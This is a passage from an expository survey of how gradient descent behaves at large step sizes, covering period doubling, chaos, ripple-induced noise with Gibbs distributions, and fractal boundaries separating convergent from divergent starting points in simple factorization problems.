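where n is the number of examples. One step size can put different examples in different phases. If three examples have a = 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8, the first error converges, the second alternates between two values and the third is in the chaotic phase. The largest aᵢ determines what happens to the total loss, which converges to zero if that value is at most 1 and diverges if it exceeds 2. In between, the loss stays bounded but never converges to zero.

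The same reduction covers a two-layer network whose hidden units square their inputs. Chen and colleagues train the hidden weights u₁, …, uₘ and keep the output weights at 1. With orthogonal examples in d dimensions, one update multiplies all the products Xᵢ·u₁, …, Xᵢ·uₘ by the same factor, 1 − zᵢ. The error on example i therefore follows the cubic map with

aᵢ = 2η‖Xᵢ‖²yᵢ/(√m·d·n)

for positive labels yᵢ. Adding hidden units changes the scale of a but creates no new kind of motion.

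In simulations with 80 orthogonal examples in 100 dimensions, the loss and sharpness curves matched the first four phases. Real examples are rarely orthogonal. Chen and colleagues also tested 5,000 examples with random Gaussian features in 100 dimensions, which are too many to all be orthogonal, using networks of 5, 10 and 25 hidden units. They found the largest step size at which training did not diverge, about 50 for the two smaller networks and 60 for the largest, and ran 200 updates at one fifth, two fifths and so on up to the full value. The curves seemed to pass through similar phases.

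That is suggestive evidence for the early phases but weak evidence for chaos, because 200 updates are too few to distinguish chaotic motion from a long cycle or an irregular transient. No theorem settles the question either, because without orthogonality the error on each example enters the updates of the others, and the problem becomes a large system of coupled cubic maps. Additional simulations with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, produced sharpness curves that Chen and colleagues describe as roughly periodic or chaotic.

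### Two layers and the balance between them

A *deep linear network* multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation function between them. The smallest example has two layers, each a single number, and its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and their common value follows the double-well map exactly.

This would be a special case of little interest if small differences between the weights grew. According to *The Map Behind the Flow*, they usually shrink. One update multiplies the imbalance w₁² − w₂² by

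1 − η²r², where r = w₁w₂ − 1

Gradient flow preserves the imbalance, but with finite steps, any oscillation of the error reduces it as long as |ηr| stays below √2. On the period-two orbit, two updates multiply a small difference between the weights by 3 − 2η, which shrinks it for η between 1 and 2. In numerical tests, the difference also shrank on average along the chaotic trajectories, up to η = 2.

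*State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that for η between 1 and √5 − 1, the full motion converges to a balanced period-two orbit from almost every starting point in a region that the proof certifies. Chen and Bruna had earlier observed convergence to period-two orbits in matrix factorization but did not fully prove it.

A ReLU unit follows only the early part of the sequence. A single unit with input weight w, output weight v and loss ½(v·ReLU(w) − 1)² behaves exactly like the two-layer linear network while w is positive. Once w falls to zero or below, both gradients vanish and the unit is permanently inactive. If w and v start equal in the positive well, this cannot happen for step sizes up to √27/2 − 1 ≈ 1.598. Above that value, trajectories in the double well start to cross between wells, but the ReLU unit stops learning at its first crossing.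 In simulations above this threshold, most active trajectories eventually became inactive.

### Deeper chains

Now let the chain have L layers, each a single weight, with loss ½(w₁w₂⋯w_L − 1)². If all the weights are equal, the sharpness at the minimum is L, so gradient descent can settle there only for step sizes below 2/L. To compare chains of different depth, we can write the step size as η = 2c/L, which puts the stability threshold at c = 1 for every L.

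The output of the chain is u = x^L. One update changes it to

u(1 − (2c/L)u^(1−2/L)(u − 1))^L

In a deeper chain each weight changes by a smaller fraction, but the output multiplies more of these changes together. Since (1 − q/L)^L approaches e^(−q) as L grows, the update approaches

u → u·exp(2cu(1 − u))

Maps of this type come from population biology, where they are known as Ricker maps. *The Map Behind the Flow* computes the thresholds of the limit, which are close to those of the two-layer chain:

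| Change in behavior | c with two layers | c in the limit of infinite depth |
|---|---|---|
| the loss can rise on the way to the minimum | 0.828 | 0.722 |
| a stable period-two orbit appears | 1 | 1 |
| the period-two orbit becomes unstable | 1.236 | 1.252 |
| the period-doubling cascade ends | 1.302 | 1.327 |
| bounded motion ends | 2 | never |

Depth therefore changes the step sizes at which the behaviours appear far more than it changes their order. With a chain of 100 layers, gradient descent goes through the same sequence up to the onset of chaos as with a chain of two, but at step sizes about 50 times smaller.

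The limiting map has no divergent phase because a very large output makes the exponential factor tiny, so the next output is close to zero. But bounded motion is not necessarily useful. With c = 3, an output of 0.63 jumps to about 2.55 and then falls to about 10⁻¹⁰. It then grows so slowly that it takes more than a billion updates to return to ordinary size.

Chains of finite depth can still diverge. The escape boundary lies at an output of roughly √(L/c), which grows without limit as the depth L increases, but the weights at the boundary stay close to their values at the minimum. For 100 layers and c = 1, the iterates diverge if the weights all start at the same value, more than about 2.4 percent above 1. From starting points inside the boundary, the iterates of a 100-layer chain can stay bounded up to c ≈ 4.5, compared with c = 2 for two layers.

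### Several thresholds in wide networks

In wider networks the layers are matrices, and training fits their product to a target matrix M. The singular value decomposition splits M into separate directions, each with a strength sᵢ called its *singular value*. If the layers begin aligned with these directions, gradient descent treats each direction as an independent chain. When the layers share the strength equally, direction i becomes unstable at

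ηᵢ = 2/(L·sᵢ^(2−2/L))

The strongest direction has the lowest threshold, so it starts to oscillate while the others still converge.

Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, tested this with a three-layer network and a target with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9. The formula gives thresholds of about 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356. As the step size passed each threshold, another singular value of the network's output began to oscillate, and the oscillations grew with the step size. They also say that deeper networks need smaller steps because the sharpness, L·s₁^(2−2/L), grows with depth. This holds when s₁ is at least 1, but the sharpness can fall with depth when s₁ is smaller. With s₁ = 0.1, it falls from 0.2 at two layers to about 0.14 at three.

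Their main theorem concerns period-two orbits in which each of the strongest p singular values alternates between a value below its target and one above it, while the rest stay at their targets. When the singular values are far apart, the theorem's range extends to 2√2 times the threshold of the p-th direction. The orbit exists throughout that range, but it cannot attract typical trajectories in all of it. The analysis of single chains shows that it loses stability at about 1.24 to 1.25 times the threshold, and a two-layer chain diverges at twice the threshold.

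The evidence for the later stages is numerical. For a three-layer network and a 5 × 5 target with singular values 10, 6 and 3, Ghosh and colleagues plotted the long-run singular values and Hessian eigenvalues against the step size. Both plots show period doubling leading to chaos, as in the double well.

The proofs assume that the layers are aligned and become equally strong. In experiments that relaxed these assumptions, layers that began as arbitrary rotations became aligned after some updates. Layers that began with very different strengths stayed imbalanced, but the singular values oscillated by the same amount as in a balanced network.

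Alignment can nevertheless fail when two singular values are close. Ghosh and colleagues list further Hessian eigenvalues at the minimum, which for two layers include s₁ + s₂. They argue that oscillations never occur in the corresponding directions, because these are perpendicular to the weights. That holds for perfectly aligned layers, but *The Map Behind the Flow* examines what happens after a small rotation. With two layers, the strongest direction on its period-two orbit and the second at rest, the rotation fades only if

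η(s₁ + s₂) < 2

For singular values 1 and 0.9, the first direction begins to oscillate at η = 1, alignment becomes unstable at about 1.053, and the second direction reaches its own threshold at about 1.111. Alignment remains stable at every step size where the period-two orbit is stable only if s₂ is less than about 0.618 times s₁. In simulations with step sizes beyond the alignment limit, the two directions kept mixing and the loss never reached zero. No single-variable map can reproduce this kind of oscillation.

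## How can gradient descent without randomness behave like a random process?

On the double well at η = 2, the long-run statistics of gradient descent follow exactly from angle tripling. Few losses allow such a calculation, but Kong and Tao studied a class for which a short formula approximates the statistics. In this class, the loss is the sum of a smooth large-scale shape f₀ and fine ripples f₁, whose width is proportional to a small number ε. A simple example is

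L(x) = x²/2 + ε sin(x/ε)

Each ripple is 2πε wide and 2ε high from trough to crest. The slope of the loss is x + cos(x/ε), so the ripples contribute a slope between −1 and 1 no matter how small ε is. With ε = 10⁻⁶, a plot of L looks like a plain parabola, but the loss has about 318,000 local minima between x = −1 and x = 1.

If the step size η is well below ε, gradient descent converges to one of these local minima. From x = 5, it moves down the parabola until the first ripple stops it, close to x = 1. If η exceeds the stability threshold of f₀, which is 2 for this parabola, the iterates diverge. Between these extremes, the steps are too long to follow the ripples but short enough to follow the parabola, and gradient descent can behave as if it were following the slope of f₀ with random noise added.

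### Ripples as a source of noise

With η = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, one update is

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ − 0.1 cos(xₜ/ε)

A typical step crosses about ten thousand ripples. The next push on the iterate depends on where it lands within a ripple, which is determined by the digits of x from about the sixth decimal place onward. Those digits are almost unrelated to the iterate's position on the parabola, so the cosine acts much like a random number, although x determines it completely.

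Kong and Tao compare this map with a truly random one,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηf₀′(xₜ) + ηζₜ,

where ζₜ is a fresh random draw at each step. For the sine ripple, ζ is the cosine of a random angle. It has mean 0 and variance σ² = 1/2, and it never leaves the interval from −1 to 1.

The main condition on the ripples is that their slopes have nearly the same distribution in every small patch. Ripples can meet this condition without being periodic, as the sum ε sin(x/ε) + ε sin(√2x/ε) does.

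A theorem links the two maps through their invariant distributions. Suppose that, for a sequence of ever smaller ε, the deterministic map has invariant distributions with a probability density. If these distributions approach a limit that also has a density, and a further continuity condition holds, the limit is an invariant distribution of the random map. The density requirement matters because it excludes distributions with all their weight on one stationary point, which are always invariant under gradient descent but involve no irregular motion.

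The two maps share these statistics even though they have opposite effects on the distance between neighboring points. When f₀ is a parabola, two copies of the random map that receive the same noise move closer together. Under the deterministic map, neighboring points separate because they sit at different places on a ripple and receive different pushes.

A common way to study gradient descent is to replace it with a smooth flow on a slightly altered loss, L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² plus further corrections. This approach fails here because each additional derivative of the ripple brings a factor of 1/ε. Successive corrections therefore grow like powers of η/ε, and once η exceeds some multiple of ε, adding more of them makes the approximation worse.

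### The Gibbs distribution

A function is *strongly convex* if its curvature never falls below some positive number μ. If f₀ is strongly convex with curvature bounded above, and η is small enough, the random map has exactly one invariant distribution and approaches it exponentially fast. The proof again follows two copies that receive the same noise. Each step multiplies the gap between them by at most 1 − ημ. In the parabola example, this factor is 0.9, so 44 steps reduce the gap to less than 1 percent of its initial size.

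If the noise also has the same variance σ² in every direction and no correlation between directions, the invariant distribution is close to

p(x) ∝ exp(−2f₀(x)/(ησ²))

This is a *Gibbs distribution*, a form from statistical physics in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. Here the large-scale loss f₀ acts as the energy and ησ²/2 as the temperature. The formula balances the downhill movement in each step, η∇f₀, against the variance added by the noise, η²σ². Dividing the movement by half the variance gives 2∇f₀/(ησ²), the slope of the exponent. Kong and Tao prove that the error of the approximation is of order η².

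For the parabola with sine ripples, the formula gives a normal distribution with variance η/4. At η = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.16. The random map's exact variance is ησ²/(2 − η), which is about 0.0263, compared with 0.025 from the formula. The formula is less accurate in the tails, because a normal distribution extends to infinity, while noise that never exceeds 1 in magnitude can't keep the iterates more than 1 away from zero.

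The large step reaches a lower loss than the small one. Tiny steps from x = 5 stop near x = 1, where the loss is about 0.5. With η = 0.1, the iterates hover around zero with an average loss of about 0.013. They never settle, although lowering η narrows their spread. Kong and Tao expect that averaging the iterates over time would reduce the fluctuation, as it does for stochastic gradient descent, but they did not study this.

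### How strong is the chaos?

The slope of the gradient descent map on the example is 1 − η + (η/ε) sin(x/ε). When η is much larger than ε, the last term dominates. If the iterates visit all parts of the ripples equally often, the average of log |sin(x/ε)| is −log 2, and the Lyapunov exponent is approximately

χ ≈ log(η/ε) − log 2

With η = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the exponent is about 10.8 per step, so each step widens a small gap by a factor of roughly 50,000. Two starting points that differ in the sixteenth decimal place follow visibly different paths after three steps. Under angle tripling, the exponent is only about 1.1.

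This estimate does not depend on the shape of f₀, because the curvature of f₀ is tiny compared with that of the ripples. Kong and Tao tested the formula with f₀ = (x² − 1)², which has two wells, and found the predicted constant of about −0.69.

The estimate becomes positive at η = 2ε, and Kong and Tao treat this as the approximate threshold for chaos. The real onset comes later. At η = 2ε, the bottom of a ripple has only just lost its stability, and the iterates settle on a period-two orbit instead of visiting all parts of the ripple. If f₀ is flat, the stages can be worked out from the map y → y − (η/ε) sin y, where y is the distance from the bottom of a ripple in units of ε:

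| η/ε | What changes inside a ripple |
|---|---|
| 2 | the bottom loses stability and a period-two orbit appears |
| π ≈ 3.14 | this orbit gives way to two mirror-image period-two orbits |
| √(π² + 2) ≈ 3.45 | these orbits give way to orbits of period four |
| about 3.5 | chaos begins inside the ripple |
| about 4.60 | iterates begin to leave the ripple |

The simulations match this sequence. With f₀ = x⁴/4, which is almost flat near zero, Kong and Tao found a period-two orbit at η = 2.5ε and placed the onset of chaos around 3.5ε.

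At step sizes between about 3.5ε and 4.60ε, the chaos is local, so an iterate moves irregularly but stays in the ripple where it began. Trajectories in the double well similarly stay on one side of the hill when η is below about 1.598. Above about 4.60ε, the chaos can become global, with iterates moving from ripple to ripple and exploring f₀, and only then can it produce the Gibbs distribution.

The value 4.60 comes from a map that physicists studied long before it appeared in optimization. Korabel and Klages's *Fractality of deterministic diffusion in the nonhyperbolic climbing sine map* studies X → X + a sin(2πX), which is gradient descent on sine ripples with a flat f₀ and a = η/(2πε). Iterates first cross from one ripple to the next at a ≈ 0.7326, which corresponds to η/ε ≈ 4.60.

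Their results also test whether ripples act as noise. If successive pushes were independent, the mean squared distance from the start would grow by η²/2 per step. At large η/ε, the growth follows this prediction only on a coarse scale, with finer and finer oscillations around it. In some windows of step sizes, the motion is regular, and the iterates either stay in a limited region or move steadily in one direction, depending on the window. Just above η = 2πε, for example, a stable orbit advances by exactly one ripple at every step.

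According to Korabel and Klages, such windows fill about 22 percent of the range from 4.60ε to 10.95ε. They fill 10 percent of the next range and 7 percent of the one after that, which ends at about 23.5ε. Chaos is therefore common above the escape threshold but not guaranteed at any particular step size, and treating the motion as noise becomes more reliable as η/ε grows.

### The chaos theorem

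Kong and Tao prove that chaos occurs for a broad class of losses with one parameter. They assume that the curvature of f₀ never exceeds K in magnitude and that the slope of f₀ goes to +∞ on the far right and −∞ on the far left. Then, for every fixed step size below 1/K, the gradient descent map is Li–Yorke chaotic once ε is small enough.

The proof uses four points x₁ < x₂ < x₃ < x₄ near a stationary point of f₀, where the large-scale shape is almost level and the ripples control the slope. The map leaves x₁ and x₃ in place, sends x₂ to the right of x₄, and sends x₄ to the left of x₁. Since the map is continuous, it sends some point b between x₁ and x₂ to x₄, and some point a between x₁ and b to b. The orbit that starts at a therefore rises to b, then to x₄, and then falls below a, which is the same pattern used to prove Li–Yorke chaos for the cubic map.

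The argument depends on the order of points on a line, so it doesn't extend to losses with several parameters. Even with one parameter, the chaos it guarantees may stay inside a single ripple, and a stable cycle may still attract almost every trajectory, as in the periodic windows of the double well.

With more parameters, the evidence for chaos is the Lyapunov exponent, which Kong and Tao compute by averaging the logarithm of the largest stretching factor at each step. Like Park and Yun's measure, this average can overstate how fast trajectories separate. For sine and cosine ripples in two dimensions, it is log(η/ε) − 0.27, while the true exponent is close to log(η/ε) − 0.69. The difference is too small to matter when η/ε is in the thousands, but it could matter near the onset of chaos.

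### What the simulations found

The main simulation used f₀ = x⁴/4 with sine ripples, η = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶. This f₀ is convex, but its curvature is zero at the minimum, so it isn't strongly convex and the Gibbs theorem doesn't cover it. The formula predicts a density proportional to exp(−x⁴/η), which is flatter at the center than a normal distribution and has a standard deviation of about 0.33.

Kong and Tao tested this prediction in two ways. To test for mixing, they ran many starting points for the same number of steps and made a histogram of the final positions. To test for ergodicity, they made a histogram of all the positions along a single long trajectory. Both histograms matched the predicted density, as did the histograms for the non-repeating ripple with the √2 term.

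Another simulation used a ripple that violates the theory's conditions because its width varies from place to place and it almost vanishes at some points. The iterates still moved irregularly over the whole of f₀. Kong and Tao saw similar motion when they added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and when they trained a small neural network.

In two dimensions, they used the Matyas function,

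f₀(x, y) = 0.26(x² + y²) + 0.48xy,

with ripples of size ε = 10⁻⁷ in each coordinate. Its curvature is 1 along one diagonal and 0.04 along the other, so the Gibbs formula predicts a cloud of iterates five times as long in one direction as in the other. The deterministic map, the random map and the formula agreed closely.

### Escaping from large valleys

Global chaos lets gradient descent escape from the small minima that the ripples create. *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* describes this escape as an alternative to escaping through the noise of stochastic gradients. Whether the iterates can also leave a valley of f₀ depends on how steep the valley's sides are.

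Kong and Tao examined f₀ = k(x² − 1)² with sine ripples. The ripples can add at most 1 to the slope, so they can push an iterate uphill only where the slope of f₀ is below 1. The steepest part of the hill between the two wells has slope 8k/(3√3), so the ripples can push an iterate up that part only if k is below 3√3/8, or about 0.65. In simulations with η = 0.05, iterates crossed between the wells at k = 0.02. At k = 5, they stayed in the well where they began, and each well had its own long-run distribution.

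Below the limit, crossings can happen but may be rare. The double well from the earlier sections has k = 1/4. At η = 0.05, the Gibbs formula gives a density at the hilltop about two billionths of that at the minima, so a run of ordinary length would probably never cross. With k = 0.02 and the same η, the ratio is about one fifth. Kong and Tao conjecture, but do not prove, that the formula also applies to nonconvex shapes like these.

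### Missing steps in the proof

Kong and Tao do not prove that the deterministic map reaches the Gibbs distribution. They prove exponential convergence only for the random map and give no convergence rate for the deterministic one. The evidence that the deterministic map is ergodic and mixing comes from simulations and from the observation that chaotic systems often have these properties. The Lyapunov formula also assumes ergodicity. The theorem that links the two maps requires a continuity condition that Kong and Tao describe as strong and hard to verify.

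Two counterexamples with one parameter show that a proof would need to assume more than fine ripples and a large step. For any periodic ripple, Kong and Tao construct a convex f₀ and a large step size for which every trajectory stays bounded but no spread-out invariant distribution exists. For any f₀ and step size, they also construct an arbitrarily narrow periodic ripple with the same result.

Both constructions give the loss a curvature of exactly 1/η throughout a short interval. The slope of the gradient descent map, 1 − ηL″, is zero there, so one update sends the whole interval to a single point. If this point is a fixed point, any iterate that enters the interval stops moving one step later, so a trajectory might look random for a long time and then stop.

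Li–Yorke chaos does not imply that every trajectory eventually enters the interval, although the proofs rely on it for that conclusion, because it guarantees periodic orbits, and these can avoid the interval forever. The trap does exist, but it requires a precise match between the curvature and the step size that ordinary ripples are unlikely to have.

Proving that random behavior emerges is easier if the source of chaos is separate from the loss. Lim, Wan and Şimşekli (2022), in *Chaotic Regularization and Heavy-Tailed Limits for Deterministic Gradient Descent*, took this approach because the step size needed for chaos depends on the problem and can be hard to find. They perturb gradient descent with an independent chaotic system, the Thaler map, whose statistics are already known.

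The Thaler map can stay near zero for many steps. Small pushes in the same direction then accumulate into a large jump. As the step size tends to zero and the perturbations are rescaled with it, the process approaches gradient flow driven by *heavy-tailed* noise, in which very large jumps are much more common than in a normal distribution. Unless all the jumps have the same sign, the construction draws their signs at random, so it is not entirely deterministic. The result applies to this modified algorithm and does not resolve the open questions about ordinary gradient descent.

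### Do real losses have such ripples?

Kong and Tao suggest that the underlying distribution of the data gives a neural network's loss its large-scale shape, while noise in individual examples adds small ripples. They also sketch a two-layer network whose loss would meet their conditions near a minimum. Its hidden units apply a sine function. Changing the weight w in sin(wx) by 2π/x completes a full cycle, so a large input x produces narrow ripples. Most networks use units such as ReLU, which do not oscillate.

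Forecasting may provide a more natural example. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, as a model has to predict further ahead, the loss gains more and more minima and maxima along a line between two parameter settings. In the limit of an infinite horizon, the loss surface becomes a *fractal*, with structure at every scale.

*Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) reported that image classifiers encounter fractal-like structure in the loss at the start of training and flatter regions later. It estimated a fractal dimension of about 1.8 for one two-dimensional view of the loss of a ResNet-14, an image-recognition network. This number can't be the dimension of the loss surface, because a continuous surface has a dimension of at least 2.

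In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) trained three kinds of image classifier until the loss had almost stopped falling, then plotted the loss along the gradient, the direction in which gradient descent moves. Near the minimum, the loss was convex and grew more slowly than a quadratic. Over a wider range, they saw a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one. This loss has more than one scale, but it doesn't have a dense series of ripples.

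The difference matters because such a well can produce regular motion instead of chaos, even though it has structure at several scales. Ma and colleagues prove that if a one-parameter loss is convex and symmetric, and its curvature falls steadily toward zero away from the minimum, gradient descent with any step size above the stability threshold converges to a period-two orbit from almost every starting point.

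*Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes* (Ly and Gong, 2025) gives more recent evidence for roughness. It models the loss as *multifractal*, meaning its roughness varies from place to place. Near a given point, the loss changes by an amount of order δᴴ over a small distance δ, where H is between 0 and 1 and a smaller H means a rougher surface. The main example is a random surface on a two-dimensional grid, with H between 0.3 and 0.7. The grid spacing sets the smallest scale, and interpolation makes the surface smooth enough for gradient descent.

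At large step sizes, gradient descent on this surface settles into a distribution over a whole basin instead of converging to a single minimum. The distribution gradually spreads over larger structures as the step size grows, whereas the change is more abrupt on a surface with two-scale ripples. Ly and Gong derive a Gibbs distribution for the basins, but their derivation uses Kong and Tao's idea that fine structure acts as noise, so it does not test that idea independently.

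The chaos in this model is also much weaker than on sine ripples. Over the step sizes where the sharpness stayed near 2/η, the Lyapunov exponent averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so some estimates must have been close to zero or negative. Crossing the stability threshold, which Ly and Gong identify with the onset of chaos, only means that gaps grow in one direction for one step. A stable period-two orbit on the double well isn't chaotic, yet its sharper point is also above the threshold.

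To compare the model with a real network, Ly and Gong trained a VGG-16 image classifier and examined two-dimensional sections of its loss after 1, 10 and 20 passes through the data. The sections had a wide range of roughness, and the network's parameters moved toward a smoother basin. But the sections followed random directions, and two-dimensional sections show little of a space with millions of dimensions. Ly and Gong acknowledge that testing the model in higher dimensions would need new methods.

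The Hessian gives a more direct test because it measures curvature at a point, so it can detect ripples too narrow to see on a plot. A loss with sine ripples curves downward at about half of all points, as strongly as it curves upward at the others. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found only a small amount of downward curvature throughout training. The loss between pairs of possible next updates also looked convex at every stage. These results are strong evidence against dense ripples in the networks the paper examined.

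Evidence about the large-scale structure of the loss is less decisive. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the loss as a set of connected wide valleys, because paths of almost zero loss link minima from separate training runs. Those paths could have shallow ripples that don't raise the loss noticeably, so connected valleys could occur in either a smooth or a finely rippled loss.

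## Can a tiny change in the starting point change the outcome?

In the chaotic motion described so far, the iterates never come to rest. Gradient descent can also converge and still be unpredictable, because a tiny change in the starting point can send it to a different minimum. Liang and Montúfar proved this for the problem of writing a number y as the inner product of two vectors, with the loss

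L(u, v) = ½(u·v − y)²

Every pair with u·v = y is a minimum. If u and v are single numbers and y = 1, the minima include (1, 1), (−1, −1), (2, 0.5) and (100, 0.01). They all have zero loss, but their sharpness, ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², ranges from 2 at (1, 1) to about 10,000 at (100, 0.01).

### The exact critical step size

Let S = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² and e = u·v − y at the starting point. For almost every start, gradient descent converges to a minimum if the step size is below

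η* = min{ 1/|y|, 8/(S + √(S² − 16ye)) }

and fails to converge to any minimum if it is above.

The first term comes from the flattest minima, whose sharpness is 2|y|. When η exceeds 1/|y|, even this sharpness is above the stability threshold 2/η. The second term depends on the starting point. For y = 1 and u = v = 2, S is 8 and e is 3, so the square root is √(64 − 48) = 4 and the second term is 8/12. The critical step size is therefore 2/3. Since u = v, this run follows the double-well map, whose escape boundary √(1 + 2/η) equals the starting value of 2 at the same step size. An earlier guarantee by Wang and colleagues covers this starting point only for step sizes up to 1/3.

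Starting from u = v = 1.2, the second term is 2, so the first term sets the limit at η = 1. For η just below 1, the iterates overshoot slightly and settle at (1, 1) without chaos. The sensitivity described below occurs when the second term sets the limit, which requires starting far from the flattest minima.

A short calculation shows why this limit is sharp. For η below 1/|y|, the step size is below the second term exactly when the quantity

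g = 4 − ηS + η²ye

is positive. One update multiplies g by 1 + η²e(u·v), which is always positive in this range of step sizes. The sign of g therefore never changes. The starts with g > 0 fill an ellipsoid, and almost all of them converge, while almost all starts outside it diverge. For y = 1 and η = 0.2, the boundary is the ellipse u² + v² − 0.2uv = 19.8, which passes through (3.32, 3.32) and (3, −3).

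### Which minimum does a run reach?

From (2, 2) with y = 1, u and v stay equal, so gradient descent can reach only (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The outcome depends on the step size:

| Step size η | Outcome from (2, 2) |
|---|---|
| below 0.333 | (1, 1) |
| 0.333 to 0.605 | (−1, −1) |
| 0.605 to 0.657 | (1, 1) |
| 0.657 to 0.665 | (−1, −1) |
| 0.665 to 0.667 | infinitely many further switches |
| above 0.667 | divergence |

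At each switch, the run lands exactly on (0, 0), a saddle point where the gradient is zero. At η = 1/3, it gets there in one step. Each switch is about six times closer to the critical step size than the one before.

When u and v start out unequal, gradient descent can converge to different minima along a curve. Liang and Montúfar prove that, for any step size below 1/|y|, every neighborhood of any point on the boundary g = 0, however small, contains starting points that lead to minima of every possible norm. It also contains starting points that lead to minima with arbitrarily large imbalance between u and v, and others that lead to the saddle.

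Some of these outcomes have probability zero, because a minimum with sharpness above 2/η repels nearby iterates and a run can reach it only by landing on it exactly. A second theorem excludes such runs and shows that, for every interval of sharpness between 2|y| and 2/η, any neighborhood of a boundary point contains a positive volume of starting points that lead to a minimum with sharpness in that interval. With y = 1 and η = 0.2, a starting point drawn at random from a tiny disk around a boundary point can lead to a minimum with sharpness anywhere from 2 to 10.

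In one experiment, Liang and Montúfar ran gradient descent from 640,000 points in a 0.3-by-0.3 square that crossed the boundary. The norms and imbalances of the final minima varied widely, as did the number of steps needed to reach them. The preference for flat or balanced minima that researchers have found at smaller step sizes does not hold here.

Small steps nearly preserve the imbalance u² − v², which makes the final minimum easy to predict. Liang and Montúfar show that when u and v are single numbers and the step size is large, any continuous function of the parameters that stays unchanged along every trajectory must be constant, so no such function can replace the imbalance for predicting the minimum.

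### Angle tripling on the boundary

A run that starts exactly on the boundary g = 0 stays on it. There, the scaled error z = ηe follows the map

z → z³ − 3z

on the interval from −2 to 2. With z = 2 cos φ, this is the angle-tripling map again, but unlike in the double well at η = 2, it governs only trajectories on the boundary.

Trajectories on the boundary never leave it, so the topological entropy of the whole system is at least log 3, the entropy of angle tripling. Gradient descent also has periodic orbits of every length.

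These facts alone do not make convergent runs unpredictable, because a random start almost never lies on the boundary. To connect the boundary to convergent runs, Liang and Montúfar follow the updates backward. For y = 1 and η = 0.2, gradient descent alternates between (3, −3) and (−3, 3) if it starts at either point. This orbit lies on the boundary and repels nearby points. For any minimum, there is a sequence of earlier and earlier points that leads back toward this orbit. Runs that pass close to the orbit can therefore converge to any minimum.

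Because of angle tripling, the points that eventually land on this orbit are dense along the boundary, just as fractions with a power of three in the denominator are dense between 0 and 1. So near any boundary point, some starting point will move close to the orbit and then leave it toward the desired minimum.

### How close to the limit must a run be?

We can get a rough answer from g, which is at least 2 at a stable minimum because e is zero and S is at most 2/η there. A run that starts with a small positive g must stay near the boundary until g reaches about 2. During typical irregular motion on the boundary, g grows on average by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6 per step, while small differences along the boundary triple.

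If g starts at 0.02, this phase lasts about five steps and magnifies a small difference roughly 200 times. If g starts at 0.000002, it lasts about 14 steps and magnifies the difference about 7 million times. A change in the starting point that is not much smaller than g can therefore alter the outcome substantially. A rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place would matter only if g were around 10⁻¹⁴.

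A step size a few percent below the critical value removes the finest sensitivity, but gradient descent may still not converge to the nearest minimum. From (2, 2), the last three switches in the table occur about 9, 1.5 and 0.2 percent below the critical value. The first switch in the table occurs at half the critical value and is a single switch with no fine structure.

A theorem for the regularized version of the problem makes the role of half the limit precise. *L2 regularization* discourages large weights by adding (ρ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) to the loss, where ρ sets its strength. If ρ is positive but smaller than |y|, the minima have equal norms, and when u and v are single numbers only two remain. Let Q = S + √(S² − 16ye). As long as ρ is at most 1/η − |y| and at most 1/(2η), almost every start satisfies two rules:

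- If η < 8/(4ρ + Q), gradient descent converges to a minimum.
- If η < 4/(4ρ + Q), it converges to the minimum nearest the start.

For y = 1, ρ = 0.1 and a start at (2, 2), Q is 12, so these limits are about 0.645 and 0.323. With a step size between them, gradient descent still converges, but it may converge to the farther minimum.

### Why regularization makes the boundary fractal

Without regularization, the boundary between starting points that converge and those that diverge is a smooth ellipsoid, apart from a set of starting points with zero volume. Adding even a little regularization makes the boundary fractal, because gradient descent folds parameter space.

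One unregularized update multiplies the sum u + v by 1 − ηe and the difference u − v by 1 + ηe. If ηe is between −1 and 1, both keep their direction. If ηe is above 1, the sum reverses, and if it is below −1, the difference reverses. These three cases correspond to different regions of parameter space. When u and v are single numbers, one update stretches part of each region across the same neighborhood of the boundary, so the update covers that neighborhood three times. It also makes the boundary cover itself three times. Any feature near the boundary must have three smaller counterparts that one update maps onto it, and each of those has three counterparts of its own.

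On the ellipse, folding has no feature with any width to copy. The curve of minima u·v = y continues outside the ellipse, but the minima there are unstable. A run that lands exactly on this part of the curve stays there, but a run that lands slightly to one side almost always diverges. Folding copies the curve into an infinitely fine pattern of lines with no area.

Regularization gives the lines width. It shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − ηρ at every step, in addition to the change caused by the error. If u and v are large but their product is almost exactly right, the error is tiny at first, and the weights can shrink to a safe size before the error becomes large. Starts like these form a spike that extends outward from the convergence region. For y = 0, Liang and Montúfar prove that such a spike has no end. There are positive constants a and b such that almost every start with

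|u·v| < a·exp(−bS)

converges, however large S is. For other targets, they observed the same shape in experiments.

Folding then copies the spike at smaller and smaller scales. If we describe each starting point only by u·v and S, the convergence boundary provably consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself. A simulation with y = 0.5, ρ = 0.2 and η = 1 gave an estimate of about 1.249 for the boundary's fractal dimension, compared with 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a filled region. The estimate used boxes whose widths differed by a factor of at most 64, so the third decimal place is unreliable.

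The regularization strength ρ affects how visible the fractal is. With y = 0.8, the spikes were barely visible at ρ = 0.01 and widened as ρ increased to 0.5.

The boundary's dimension also shows how much the fractal limits prediction. If the starting point is known only to within a distance ε, the chance of predicting the wrong outcome is roughly proportional to ε raised to the *uncertainty exponent*. In a two-dimensional space, this exponent is 2 minus the dimension of the boundary. It is about 0.751 here, so halving the error rate requires about 2.5 times the precision, compared with twice the precision for a smooth boundary, where the exponent is 1.

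### Larger matrices and other networks

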